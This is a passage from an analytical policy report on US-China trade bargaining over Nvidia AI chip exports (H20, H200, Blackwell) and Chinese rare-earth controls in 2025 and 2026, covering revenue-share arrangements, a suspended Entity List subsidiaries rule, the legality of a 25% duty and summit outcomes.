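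The revenue share required nothing from Beijing, but it complicates Lutnick's account. Washington had assured Nvidia of licences in July, supposedly because China had agreed to release magnets. It began issuing them only in August, around the time that the companies agreed to pay. If China had already traded magnets for access to the H20, the US government was now also charging money for it, a cost that Nvidia might have tried to pass on to its Chinese customers.

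Krishnamoorthi objected again, telling the Associated Press that "Chip export controls aren't bargaining chips, and they're not casino chips either" (quoted in Cameron). He said the country should not gamble with its security to raise revenue. According to Fortune (2025), the economist Derek Scissors compared the arrangement to a cut in the defence budget, since both save the Treasury money but weaken security. The Wall Street Journal's editorial board instead objected that the deals were a step towards government control of private business.

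Bessent replied to such critics on 13 August and dismissed the Journal's editorial writers as "grumpy old men". He said there were "no national security concerns here" because the H20 was "four, five, six levels down the chip stack", though in June he had described it to the Senate as "very upper-end". He thought the arrangement would help Nvidia become the standard in China while taxpayers got a share, and he called it a "beta test" that the administration could extend to other industries, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Bessent* (2025).

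His reply is consistent, because the government is not selling security if H20 sales carry no risk. But in that case, BIS had little reason to require a licence in April, and without that requirement Washington would have had nothing to charge for.

The 15% payment was also less settled than Trump's announcement suggested. On 27 August, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that officials had expressed an "expectation" of receiving it but had not published a regulation requiring it. Fortune (2025) reported that the company warned investors any such request could expose it to lawsuits and help competitors that did not have to pay.

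### Did the chips arrive?

Kress said in Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that the government had begun reviewing licence applications in late July and that some Chinese customers had since received licences, but Nvidia had not yet shipped any H20s under them. She thought the company could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth in the next quarter if "geopolitical issues" eased, though she left these sales out of its forecast. The government's 15% share of them would have been $300 million to $750 million.

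Actual sales were far smaller. Nvidia earned about $60 million from H20s under the August licences, according to its *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* for the financial year that ended in January 2026. That was just over 1% of its H20 sales in the quarter when the ban began. Washington's share would have been about $9 million. In the meantime, Nvidia had sold some of its H20 stock to a customer outside China for about $650 million.

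Beijing had begun to discourage purchases almost as soon as the licences appeared. In the week of Trump's announcement, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities were urging companies to avoid the H20. Bessent took this as a sign that they were "worried about the Nvidia chips becoming the standard in China". He may well have been right, since Lutnick had said openly that making them the standard was the aim. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* had pointed out the flaw in the American plan, which relied on keeping China dependent on US technology while the Chinese government was trying to end that dependence.

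The ban probably made Beijing's case easier to argue. Washington had just cut off a chip within days, and Chinese companies planning data centres around the H20 had to allow for that happening again. Beijing may also have been holding out for better chips, as McGuire believes. The disappointing sales were partly due to the US licences, which came late and covered only certain products and customers.

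Washington could easily have withdrawn the access, because the April requirement remained in place and BIS only had to stop granting licences. BIS had also shown that it could halt the trade by notifying Nvidia, without first publishing a rule. But threatening to do so gave Washington little leverage once Beijing was telling its companies not to buy. Chinese customers also had $4.6 billion of H20s that Nvidia sold before the ban, which BIS could not take back.

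## The 2025 truce: export rules for critical minerals

On 30 October 2025 Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Busan, South Korea, and the two governments agreed to pause several of their export controls for a year. The agreement is the clearest case of Washington pausing an export control in return for a Chinese concession. But the US control was a rule about which companies count as blacklisted, and neither government's published terms include the sale of Nvidia chips.

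The dispute behind the deal began a month earlier, on 29 September, when BIS extended its blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies. On 9 October China announced broad controls on rare earths and other materials, which the law firm Pillsbury thinks may have been a response. Trump then threatened an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Negotiators settled most of the terms in Kuala Lumpur in late October.

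### The subsidiaries rule

The Entity List is the US Bureau of Industry and Security's blacklist of foreign companies and organisations that it considers a risk to US security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to sell them controlled American goods, and officials generally presume that applications should be refused (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), a foreign company automatically faces the same restrictions as listed companies if they together own at least half of it. Previously, the restrictions covered a listed company and its branches, but not a subsidiary that was a separate legal entity, unless BIS listed it too. A listed company could therefore set up a new firm and buy through it until BIS found and listed that firm.

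BIS gives an example with four companies:

- Companies A and B are on the Entity List. BIS presumes refusal for A and reviews sales to B case by case.
- A owns 35% of Company C, and B owns 15%. Together they own 50%, so C comes under the restrictions although its own name is not on the list. It gets the stricter treatment, which is A's.
- C owns 50% of Company D, so D comes under the restrictions too.

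A and B together own 50% of C, which owns 50% of D, so their combined economic stake in D is only 25%. The rule still covers D because it treats C as a restricted owner. If A sold one percentage point of C to an outsider, the listed owners' combined stake in C would fall to 49%, and neither C nor D would be automatically restricted. However, BIS told exporters to treat a large minority stake as a warning sign.

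The rule requires exporters to work out who owns their customers, and they are liable even for good-faith mistakes. BIS estimated that suspending it for a year would mean 245 fewer licence applications. That figure probably understates the rule's effect, since many exporters would drop a customer rather than apply for a licence that officials were likely to refuse.

Nvidia's advanced chips need a licence for any buyer in China, whether or not the buyer has a blacklisted owner, so pausing the rule did not open the Chinese market to them.

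### China's mineral controls

*Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), the broadest of China's October measures, required foreign companies to get Chinese permission before exporting certain magnets, components and other materials made outside China if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. A magnet assembly worth $1,000 would need a Chinese licence if it contained $1 of Chinese dysprosium. According to Pillsbury, this was China's first attempt to apply its export control law to foreign-made goods in this way, as the United States does with chips.

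The notice also had its own 50% test, under which China would normally refuse sales to the subsidiaries of companies on its control lists. Officials would decide case by case on exports for making advanced chips or for AI research with potential military uses.

Most of these requirements were due to start on 1 December, and China agreed to pause them before then. BIS suspended the American rule six weeks after it took effect. As with the H20, much of what the two sides exchanged was relief from very recent restrictions.

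China made a more substantial concession when it suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, because that ban had been in place for almost a year. According to The Northern Miner's *China lifts export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to US*, China refines nearly 60% of the world's germanium, and the US Geological Survey estimated that the ban on gallium and germanium alone could cost the American economy $3.4 billion, about half of it in the semiconductor sector. The United States did not agree to lift the chip curbs that had prompted the ban.

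### The terms

The table combines the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) with the statement from MOFCOM, and takes the Chinese end dates from Pillsbury.

| Subject | American step | Chinese step | Original end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fentanyl | Cut the fentanyl tariff from 20% to 10% | Restrict exports of chemicals used to make the drug | None given |
| Other tariffs | Keep a 24% tariff on hold, with 10% still in force | Suspend retaliatory tariffs announced since March 2025 | 10 November 2026 for the US step |
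| Soybeans | None listed | Buy at least 12 million tonnes in the last two months of 2025, then 25 million a year | End of 2028 |
| Subsidiaries rule and October controls | Suspend the subsidiaries rule | Pause the October controls on rare earths and other materials | 9 November 2026 (US); 10 November 2026 (China) |
| Gallium, germanium and antimony | None listed | Suspend the ban on sales to the United States | 27 November 2026 |
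| Shipping | Suspend measures against China's shipping and shipbuilding industries | Suspend its countermeasures | November 2026 |

Only the White House has given soybean quantities. MOFCOM's statement mentioned "expanding agricultural product trade", and when a reporter asked for the soybean terms on 27 November, MOFCOM (2025) referred back to it.

On paper, Washington got less on minerals than it announced. The White House said China would issue general licences for rare earths, gallium and other materials, and that this would amount to "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". Pillsbury found no mention of general licences in the notices China issued after the summit. China also kept its April 2025 licensing requirement for seven rare earths, the one at issue in the London talks, and its ban on dual-use exports to the US military.

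The two accounts agree on the subsidiaries rule. MOFCOM listed the American suspension and China's pause of the October controls under a single point, and the White House listed both as part of the deal. On 11 November, MOFCOM called the American suspension an important step in carrying out the Kuala Lumpur agreement, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. pause on 50-percent ownership rule is important step* (2025). Bessent had also discussed the suspension as part of the trade negotiations on the day of the summit, according to Fox's *BIS Imposes One-Year Suspension of the “Affiliates Rule”* (2025).

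Officials linked an export control to a Chinese concession on the record at the time, and both governments gave the same account. This makes the evidence much stronger than for the H20. The one document that omits the link is the legal notice of the suspension, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025), which doesn't mention China or a trade deal and gives no reason for the pause.

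It is harder to tell how much the rule contributed to China's concession. In Rev's *The Donald Trump 2025 60 Minutes Interview* (2025), Trump credited his tariff threat, telling CBS that China "came to the table" as soon as he made it. Beijing also got lower tariffs and relief for its shipping industry. MOFCOM's pairing shows which steps the negotiators matched, but China might have accepted a different mix.

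The White House said that China had promised to end its investigations of American companies in the chip supply chain, including antitrust cases. That would seem to cover the case against Nvidia, although the White House did not name the company and China's commerce ministry mentioned only "individual cases involving relevant enterprises".

### Blackwell at Busan

On the flight to South Korea the day before the meeting, a reporter asked Trump whether he would let China buy Blackwell chips or a weaker version. Trump praised the "super-duper chip" and said, "I think we may be talking about that with President Xi", according to Rev's *Air Force One Press Gaggle 10/28/25* (2025).

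After the meeting, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed chips, but "not the Blackwell". In the Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2025) of the exchange, he also says he told Xi that buying chips was "really between you and NVIDIA". He described the US government as "the arbitrator or the referee". Greer added that Blackwell "of course" had not come up and that the talks had focused on China's rare-earth controls. China's state news agency did not mention chips in its account of the meeting, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Despite expectations, Trump did not discuss Nvidia’s Blackwell chip with Xi* (2025).

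Jensen Huang had asked for permission to sell Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China, and Trump wanted to discuss the request with Xi, but his advisers talked him out of it, according to *Trump officials torpedoed Nvidia’s push to export AI chips to China* (Wei, Ramkumar and Whelan, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report based on current and former officials. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Trump the sales would threaten national security by strengthening China's AI data centres. Greer and Lutnick, who had helped lead the trade talks, also opposed the sales.

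The officials are unnamed, and some may have wanted credit for stopping the sale. But their account fits Trump's change of tone between the two flights. Lutnick's opposition also fits his argument in July for staying one step ahead of China, since selling Blackwell would have given China much more than that approach called for.

Huang said publicly that week that Nvidia had not applied for licences to sell its newest chips to China, because Beijing had made clear that "they don't want Nvidia to be there right now". This doesn't necessarily contradict the Journal, since he could have lobbied Trump without filing an application, but it raises doubts about how much a Blackwell offer would have been worth in Busan. Two people familiar with the Chinese market, cited by Free Malaysia Today, did not expect Beijing to change its stance quickly. One of them thought Chinese buyers would still consider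 the B30A, the weaker Blackwell chip, if Washington approved it.

Wei and colleagues also report that Washington was already preparing other concessions in exchange for rare-earth magnets. It got the pause on mineral export rules without offering Blackwell, so a concession on the chip was not necessary.

Trump left some room for a later deal. In the CBS interview, he ruled out selling China the most advanced chips but said, "we will let them deal with Nvidia". MyJoyOnline pointed out that this did not exclude a less capable Blackwell. The day after the summit, Huang still hoped to sell Blackwell chips in China "someday", according to Fortune (2025).

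### Should security rules be negotiable?

BIS's reasoning supports the former officials who object to trading security controls for commercial terms. BIS issued the subsidiaries rule after consulting four other departments and concluding that the old approach was "not sufficient to adequately protect" US security or foreign policy interests. Six weeks later, it went back to the old approach for a year in exchange for minerals. The suspension notice did not withdraw BIS's earlier conclusion or offer new evidence about the risk.

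The objection also concerns the risk beyond the first year. China responded to an American security rule with mineral controls, and the United States suspended the rule within weeks. Beijing could reasonably conclude that the same method would work again. Beijing also said that the two countries would keep discussing what should happen after the suspension, so the rule became a regular subject of trade talks, although BIS had justified it by the danger of evasion.

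The case for the deal is that Washington gave up little and gained time. The United States had managed without the subsidiaries rule until that September, and BIS could still blacklist individual subsidiaries during the pause. Losing access to Chinese minerals would have hurt manufacturers immediately, as it had in the spring. Trump told CBS that the rare-earth threat was "completely gone" and that the United States would have "everything we need" from its own programme and its partners within a year to eighteen months.

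If that forecast was right, a temporary concession made sense, because China's leverage would shrink and the United States could still reinstate the rule later. The exchange was defensible as a one-year measure, but the critics' case gets stronger the longer it lasts. The harm to security grows with each extension, and the United States benefits only if it uses the time to build other sources of supply.

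### Carrying out the deal, and getting out of it

The truce involved no chip deliveries, so it can be judged by whether the two governments carried out their pauses. Both did so within two weeks of the summit. China's pause of the October controls took effect on 7 November, according to Bloomberg's *China Formalizes Rare Earth Curbs Suspension After Trade Truce* (2025). Its suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban followed on 9 November, and the American suspension took effect on 10 November.

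Washington could withdraw its concession more easily than in any of the chip cases. The suspension notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the restrictions to return on 10 November 2026 unless officials acted to stop them. After the two governments extended the truce in September 2026, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) moved the end of the suspension to 10 January 2027.

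China can reverse its side as easily. Pillsbury described the arrangement as "a conditional pause, not a full rollback", since China had also suspended its controls without repealing them. Beijing had a small advantage in timing because its pause on gallium, germanium and antimony was to run 18 days longer than the American suspension. It could therefore see whether BIS reinstated the rule before deciding whether to bring back the ban. China's November 2026 extension of the pause on some controls runs to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), and again ends after the American suspension.

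The main restraint on Washington is that bringing the rule back would give Beijing a reason to restore its mineral controls.

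## The H200 approval and the 25% share

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to customers in China. The truce with Beijing, which did not cover Nvidia chips, was less than six weeks old. In return for the approval, Nvidia agreed to pay Washington a 25% share of the sales.

Trump announced the approval on Truth Social after weeks of discussion with his advisers, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). He said that only "approved customers" would receive the chips and that the US government would take 25%. He also said that he had informed Xi Jinping and that Xi had responded favourably.

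### From 50% to 25%

Jensen Huang described the bargaining a year later, when he testified under oath to the leaders of two House committees on 1 December 2026. The committees' chairmen released the full transcript three days later with a press statement, Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). In the passages that Cameron quotes, Huang recalled that Trump "started at 50 percent". Huang thought that was too high and suggested 15%, the rate Nvidia had accepted for the H20. "And then when he decided 25 percent," Huang said, "I accepted that."

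Trump first demanded 50% of sales, Huang offered 15%, and they settled on 25%. Huang told the committees he would have liked a lower charge, but he also called the chance to compete in China "a big gift for us". He valued the Chinese market that Nvidia had left at about $100 billion a year, which helps to explain why he was willing to give up a quarter of the proceeds to return.

The 25% share goes from an American company to the US Treasury in return for permission to export, and the Chinese government pays nothing. Chinese customers may bear some of the cost through higher prices. For example, Nvidia would have to charge $40,000 for each chip to keep $30,000 after paying the share.

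Huang could not remember many of his dealings with the administration, and the two chairmen complained of "his inability to recall basic facts". He was specific about the price, however, and the final figure in his account is the one Trump had announced.

### Did China give anything in return?

Trump's remark that Xi reacted favourably to the news is the closest thing on record to a Chinese side of the bargain, but it isn't evidence of a promise. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had named the release of magnets as the concession he believed Washington was getting for the H20, but Trump named none for the H200.

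Beijing also did not act as if it had made a concession to get the H200. Huang met Trump five days before the announcement and, asked that day whether China would let its companies buy the chip, told reporters, "We don't know. We have no clue" (Taipei Times, 2025). After the announcement, Chinese regulators asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they needed and what for. Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, reported that the regulators were considering whether to let companies import the chips only if they also bought Chinese ones. By January, Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, was saying that China was "rejecting" the H200, according to Roy's *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026).

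Beijing's reluctance does not prove that it promised nothing, because it may have been holding out for Blackwell. Huang's testimony cannot rule out a private understanding between the two governments, partly because he might not have known of one. The White House had also sent his lawyers guidance urging "thoughtful consideration" of how disclosures could affect foreign policy, although his lawyer told the committees that it had not instructed him to withhold anything.

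Some critics thought the administration was trying to please Beijing without a specific bargain. In February 2026 Representatives Gregory Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, both Democrats on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused it of "sacrificing America's national and economic security to stabilize relations with China" (Kamlager-Dove, *Shelving China actions harms US national security, House Democrats say*, 2026). They were criticizing a wider pattern of American restraint. If they were right, the H200 approval was partly a goodwill gesture, which would be consistent with its timing so soon after the truce.

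The available evidence better supports the commercial explanation, that Washington sold Nvidia permission to export and told Xi about it. Huang testified to negotiations over a price, and Trump announced the result. Nobody has testified to similar negotiations with China.

### The January 2026 rule

BIS carried out the decision with a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. The rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a processing score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second.

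The H200 passes both tests, with a processing score of 15,840 and a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second. AMD's MI325X also passes. The B30A, the weaker Blackwell chip, would pass on bandwidth but fail on processing, with a score of about 30,000. A chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so Nvidia cannot design a new chip for China that fits just under the limits, as it has done before.

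An exporter that wants case-by-case review has to go through several steps, which the Bureau of Industry and Security sets out in detail:

1. The exporter tells BIS how many of the chips it has shipped to users in the United States. It lists the chip's specifications and explains any changes since launch.
2. It certifies that sales to China will not delay any American order for its advanced chips. It must also certify that they will not divert factory capacity from chips of the same or a more advanced generation for American users.
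3. It shows that its exports to China stay within the 50% cap.
4. It confirms that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and describes how the buyer will guard them and screen its own customers. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must name the intended remote users in China and several other countries.
5. BIS and other agencies decide whether to approve the licence. An exporter can meet every condition and still be refused.
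6. Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent American laboratory tests a sample and confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the application stated.

The second step could be the hardest to satisfy. TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell chips with closely related processes, so a new batch of H200s can take up capacity that American customers want for Blackwell. Chips already in stock are less of a problem. According to Tom's Hardware, two people familiar with Nvidia's supply chain told Reuters in December 2025 that the company had already given H200 production a lower priority. How hard the step is to satisfy depends largely on how strictly BIS checks the certificate, which the seller writes. The rule allows BIS to use "any methods it deems appropriate".

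The easier review also applies only to chips exported from the United States. The law firm Covington points out in *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) that BIS still presumes it should refuse applications to ship the same chips to China from another country. It also presumes refusal when a Chinese company wants H200s for a site outside China. Nvidia therefore has to bring chips made in Taiwan to the United States before it can sell them to a customer in Shanghai, which matters for both the testing and the 25% share.

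### How the 50% cap works

Under the cap, the total processing power of a chip that an exporter has sent to China and Macau may be no more than half of the total it has shipped of the same chip to users in the United States since the chip first went on sale there.

Suppose American users have received 1 million chips, each with a processing score of 16,000, close to the H200's. The chips' combined score is 16 billion. The ceiling for China is half of that, 8 billion, which equals 500,000 chips. The table shows three applications by one exporter.

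| Application | Shipped to US users since launch | Ceiling for China | Already exported to China | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 0 | 500,000 |
| Second | 1,200,000 | 600,000 | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| Third | 1,200,000 | 600,000 | 600,000 | 0 |

If exports reached the cap, China would receive a third of all H200s shipped to the two countries. By November 2026, BIS had approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s to Chinese companies. For all of them to be exported within the cap, American users would need to have received about 1.16 million.

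The cap is looser than it first appears because China's allowance is based on all the H200s American customers have bought since deliveries began in 2024. Chinese buyers could in principle receive in one year half of what Americans had accumulated over several years.

The cap leaves China with far less than half of America's total computing power because it is based only on American purchases of H200s. American companies have also been buying Blackwell chips, which China cannot import directly. As they move to newer models, their H200 purchases slow and China's limit stops rising. The cap does not count chips smuggled into China or chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

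### Can the government charge for permission to export?

Bloomberg called the 25% a surcharge, Cameron called it a licensing fee and Tom's Hardware called it an import duty. The name has legal consequences because Congress has forbidden the government to charge a fee in connection with an export licence application, and the Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." A direct 25% charge on every licensed H200 could be challenged on both grounds.

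The administration instead collects the money when the chips enter the United States. It raised tariffs at the same time as the BIS rule, on chips defined by the same performance thresholds, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). An analysis on JD Supra, a site for law firm commentary, identifies the tariff as an action under Section 232, a provision of a 1962 trade law that lets the President restrict imports that threaten national security.

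BIS gives the easier review only to chips exported from the United States, so Nvidia first imports them from Taiwan, which lets the government collect a 25% tariff when they arrive. A laboratory then tests the chips, and Nvidia sends them on to China. BIS did not mention the 25% in its rule.

This arrangement lets the government reasonably argue that it is not breaking the ban on licence fees. Nvidia owes the duty because it imports chips, and an applicant that BIS turns down owes nothing. Congress has also given the President power to impose tariffs on imports, while no statute sets a price for an export licence.

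A challenger could reply that the chips are imported only so that they can be exported. Trump announced the permission and the payment together. In a sworn account to Congress, Huang described the arrangement as a licensing mechanism that let Nvidia ship to China in return for payment, which makes the duty sound very much like a fee. It is also hard to see how a chip threatens American security by passing through an American laboratory on its way to China, or how a tariff would reduce that threat.

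The constitutional objection is more serious. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour tax on exported cargo because it was based on the value of the goods, which had little to do with how much exporters used the harbour. The 25% also rises with the value of the goods. In 1876 the Court had allowed the government to charge for stamps on tobacco bound for export, but those stamps helped prevent fraud and their price did not depend on the tobacco's value. The government could hardly defend the 25% as the cost of inspecting the chips, because the laboratories charge separately for that work.

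A court would still have to decide whether a duty collected on entry counts as a tax on exports. US customs law ordinarily refunds most of the duty on imported goods that leave the country unused. The government can keep the 25% only by withholding that refund, which makes the charge look more like an export tax. Exempting chips that stay in the United States would have the same effect, because the duty would then fall mainly on exported chips.

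The duty is easier to defend than the 15% share of H20 revenue, which officials announced without publishing a regulation requiring it. But the duty probably avoids the ban on licence fees more successfully than the ban on export taxes. Nvidia is unlikely to challenge the duty in court, since Huang told the committees that the company would "of course comply" if the government asked for the same 25% on Blackwell chips.

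### The administration's reasons and the critics' replies

Trump said the policy would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The taxpayer benefit is the easiest to check because the 25% goes to the government. The manufacturing benefit is less direct because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan.

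BIS justified the rule on security grounds, arguing that the United States needed to maintain its technological superiority. It exempted the rule from an order on cutting regulation because "its primary direct benefit is to improve national security". This justification is surprising because the rule allowed sales to China of a chip that BIS had until then presumed it should withhold. According to Tom's Hardware, officials had come to believe that H200 sales could slow China's efforts to replace American chips, while the United States kept its lead by holding back Blackwell and its successor, Rubin.

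The 25% duty works against the strategy of keeping Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia, because it makes Nvidia's chips more expensive and Huawei's more competitive. It also does not reduce any danger the chips pose in Chinese hands. The duty makes most sense as a way to raise revenue from sales the administration had already decided were acceptable.

According to NewsNation's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*, Nvidia told the Associated Press that selling to vetted commercial customers "strikes a thoughtful balance that is great for America". Several Democratic senators disagreed, warning in the same article that the chips could help China's military, make its cyberattacks more effective and strengthen its industry.

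Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren also objected to the secrecy of the process. Two weeks after Trump's announcement, they wrote to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, to demand information they said the law required him to provide (Rep. Gregory Meeks, *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute*, 2025). They received details of the first licence only around the time Nvidia disclosed it in late February 2026. They said the details left them "more concerned than ever" (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Approval of Advanced AI Chip Sales*).

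Their concern about vetting gained support in November 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing files. According to the committee, the approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the US Department of War has designated as Chinese military companies. This does not prove that BIS broke its own rule, because BIS defines military users separately.

After Huang's interview on 1 December 2026, Meeks asked why the administration "did not carefully vet and reject H200 license applications". According to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks Issues Statement on Transcribed Interview with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang testified that the administration had asked Nvidia to donate to the new White House ballroom, and the company did so shortly before Trump allowed the H200 sales.

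Meeks did not say that Huang had connected the donation to the approval, and the timing is not enough to show that Nvidia bought a licence with it. Treating the timing as proof while dismissing similar coincidences between American decisions and Chinese purchases would be inconsistent. Still, a government that asks a company for a donation while deciding whether to approve its exports invites that suspicion. Cameron reports that when the transcript came out, Meeks said it showed how far the administration had "put U.S. national security up for sale".

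The committees' Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar and Brian Mast, accused Huang of "willful blindness" to his role in national security and called on Congress to pass export-control legislation before the end of the year. The Select Committee on the CCP also highlighted a passage in which Huang accepted the need for strong licensing rules on advanced chips.

### Delivery and withdrawal

Nvidia disclosed the first licence eleven weeks after Trump's announcement. Some chips reached China later in 2026, but Nvidia had stopped shipping them by mid-November.

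Washington kept several ways to withdraw access. BIS can refuse new licences, bring back the presumption of denial, or revoke a testing laboratory's approval "at any time and for any reason". An exporter that used the laboratory then loses case-by-case review until it finds another.

The 25% share gives the government a financial reason not to use these powers, since the Treasury loses $250 million for every $1 billion of blocked sales. The government would have less to lose diplomatically, because China is not known to have promised anything in return for the H200 that it could take back if the sales ended.

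## What the two 2026 summits exchanged

President Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 and in Washington from 23 to 25 September. At the first summit China promised to buy American aircraft and farm goods. At the second the two governments extended their trade truce by two months, to 10 January 2027. Neither government announced a deal on Nvidia chips at either summit, though both meetings were opportunities to trade access to them.

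### What the two governments announced in May

The White House published its list of results on 17 May. The biggest items were Chinese purchases of an initial 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year of American farm products until 2028, on top of the soybeans it had promised in October 2025. China also renewed the expired listings of more than 400 American beef plants and resumed poultry imports from states free of bird flu.

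The Chinese version was vaguer. According to China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit*, China's Ministry of Commerce agreed that the two countries would expand trade, including in farm products, but did not confirm the American figures or mention rare earths.

| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing aircraft | Initial purchase of 200 | No figure confirmed |
| Farm goods | At least $17 billion a year in 2026 (prorated), 2027 and 2028 | Expand two-way trade; no figure confirmed |
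| Rare earths | China will address US concerns about shortages | Not in the commerce ministry's statement |
| AI | Not mentioned | The two sides will start a government dialogue |
| Nvidia chips | Not mentioned | Not in the account of the meeting |

CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* found that neither government's account of the meeting explicitly mentioned their competition over technology.

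Some of the Chinese promises are hard to check. The White House prorated the farm pledge for 2026 without giving a start date. If the count began when the summit ended, China had to buy nearly $11 billion of farm goods that year. The rare-earths promise has no quantity or deadline. China agreed only to "address U.S. concerns" about four named minerals and its restrictions on selling equipment for producing rare earths.

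The White House listed almost nothing that the United States would do in return. Trump invited Xi to Washington, and the two governments set up a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. The Board of Trade deals only with "non-sensitive goods", which are very unlikely to include advanced AI chips.

### Huang's late invitation

Jensen Huang's presence in Beijing raised hopes of a chip deal. He was not among the 16 business leaders on the White House's first list. Trump called him on 12 May, after the press noticed his absence, according to Quartz (2026). Huang then flew to Alaska and boarded Air Force One when it stopped there.

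A White House spokesman attributed the late change to scheduling. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that unnamed Nvidia sources told the Chinese news outlet Caixin that the company had prepared the arrangement two days earlier. If Trump was reacting to the news coverage, the invitation is weak evidence of what US negotiators planned to offer. If officials had arranged it beforehand, it could have been a signal to Beijing, as some observers thought.

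Trump had approved H200 sales to China five months earlier, and Chinese companies were not buying the chips, so even a deliberate signal would not have been an offer of H200s. Huang needed Beijing to let its companies place orders. He could also have been hoping to sell Blackwell chips, but Secretary of State Marco Rubio told NBC News after the summit that it would be "dumb" to sell cutting-edge technology to a country that could copy it and overtake the United States.

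### Greer's denial and Trump's remark

In a Bloomberg TV interview on 15 May, Beijing time, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said chip export controls were "not a major topic of discussion". He then went further, saying "We did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting", according to Bloomberg Government's *Greer* (2026). He also called buying the H200 a "sovereign decision" for China, the Taipei Times reported.

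Trump gave a different impression on his way home, telling reporters that China had not approved H200 purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips. He then said that the chip "did come up" in Beijing and that "something could happen on that", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026). Fudan University points out that he had said moments earlier that the subject "didn't come up".

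Both men may have been telling the truth, because Greer was talking about US export controls and Trump about whether China would buy the H200, which the United States had already agreed to sell. Greer also said that 15 to 17 American chief executives had raised their companies' concerns at the leaders' meeting, so the chip could have come up there without any negotiation over the controls.

Greer's statement is good evidence that Trump and Xi did not bargain over chip controls in their meeting. It doesn't cover the preparatory talks or other conversations in Beijing, and Greer had a reason to play the subject down, since members of both parties in Congress opposed negotiating over security controls. But Trump did not describe an exchange either. He said China was turning the chips down, and he did not connect them with aircraft, soybeans or minerals.

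Greer said that in reaching its H200 decision, the administration had considered the threats, what was available on the world market, what China could already make and the benefit of foreign sales. He did not list Chinese concessions among these factors.

### The AI safety talks

Trump said he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails" on AI. Asked which ones, he answered, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time." Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as criminal or terrorist groups.

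In *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, published before the September summit, Stan (2026) pointed out that the two governments signed nothing in Beijing. On 19 May China's foreign ministry announced that the presidents had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. The United States had not issued a similar statement when CSIS published its assessment. The two governments had met once before to discuss AI, in Geneva in May 2024, but the second meeting never took place.

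China's willingness to discuss AI safety was probably not a concession made in exchange for chips. Beijing gives up little by talking, and Chinese officials had their own reasons to want the talks. Bessent also argued that China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead in AI, and he called keeping that lead "of utmost importance". By that reasoning, selling China better chips would weaken the American position in the talks.

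### What the governments announced in September

Bessent announced the truce extension on Fox News on 23 September, the day Xi arrived. It moved the expiry date from 10 November to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). This gave the two sides more time to work on a larger trade deal and put the deadline after two more possible meetings between the presidents, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in China in November and at the G20 summit in the United States in December.

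China published eight points, which appear in full in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Four of them concern trade or technology, or might have involved a concession:

- The two presidents endorsed the truce extension, the new Board of Trade and tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction.
- The governments would hold an AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.
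- Both sides agreed that Iran should not develop nuclear weapons and that nobody should charge tolls on international waterways.
- They noted results from their cooperation against drug trafficking.

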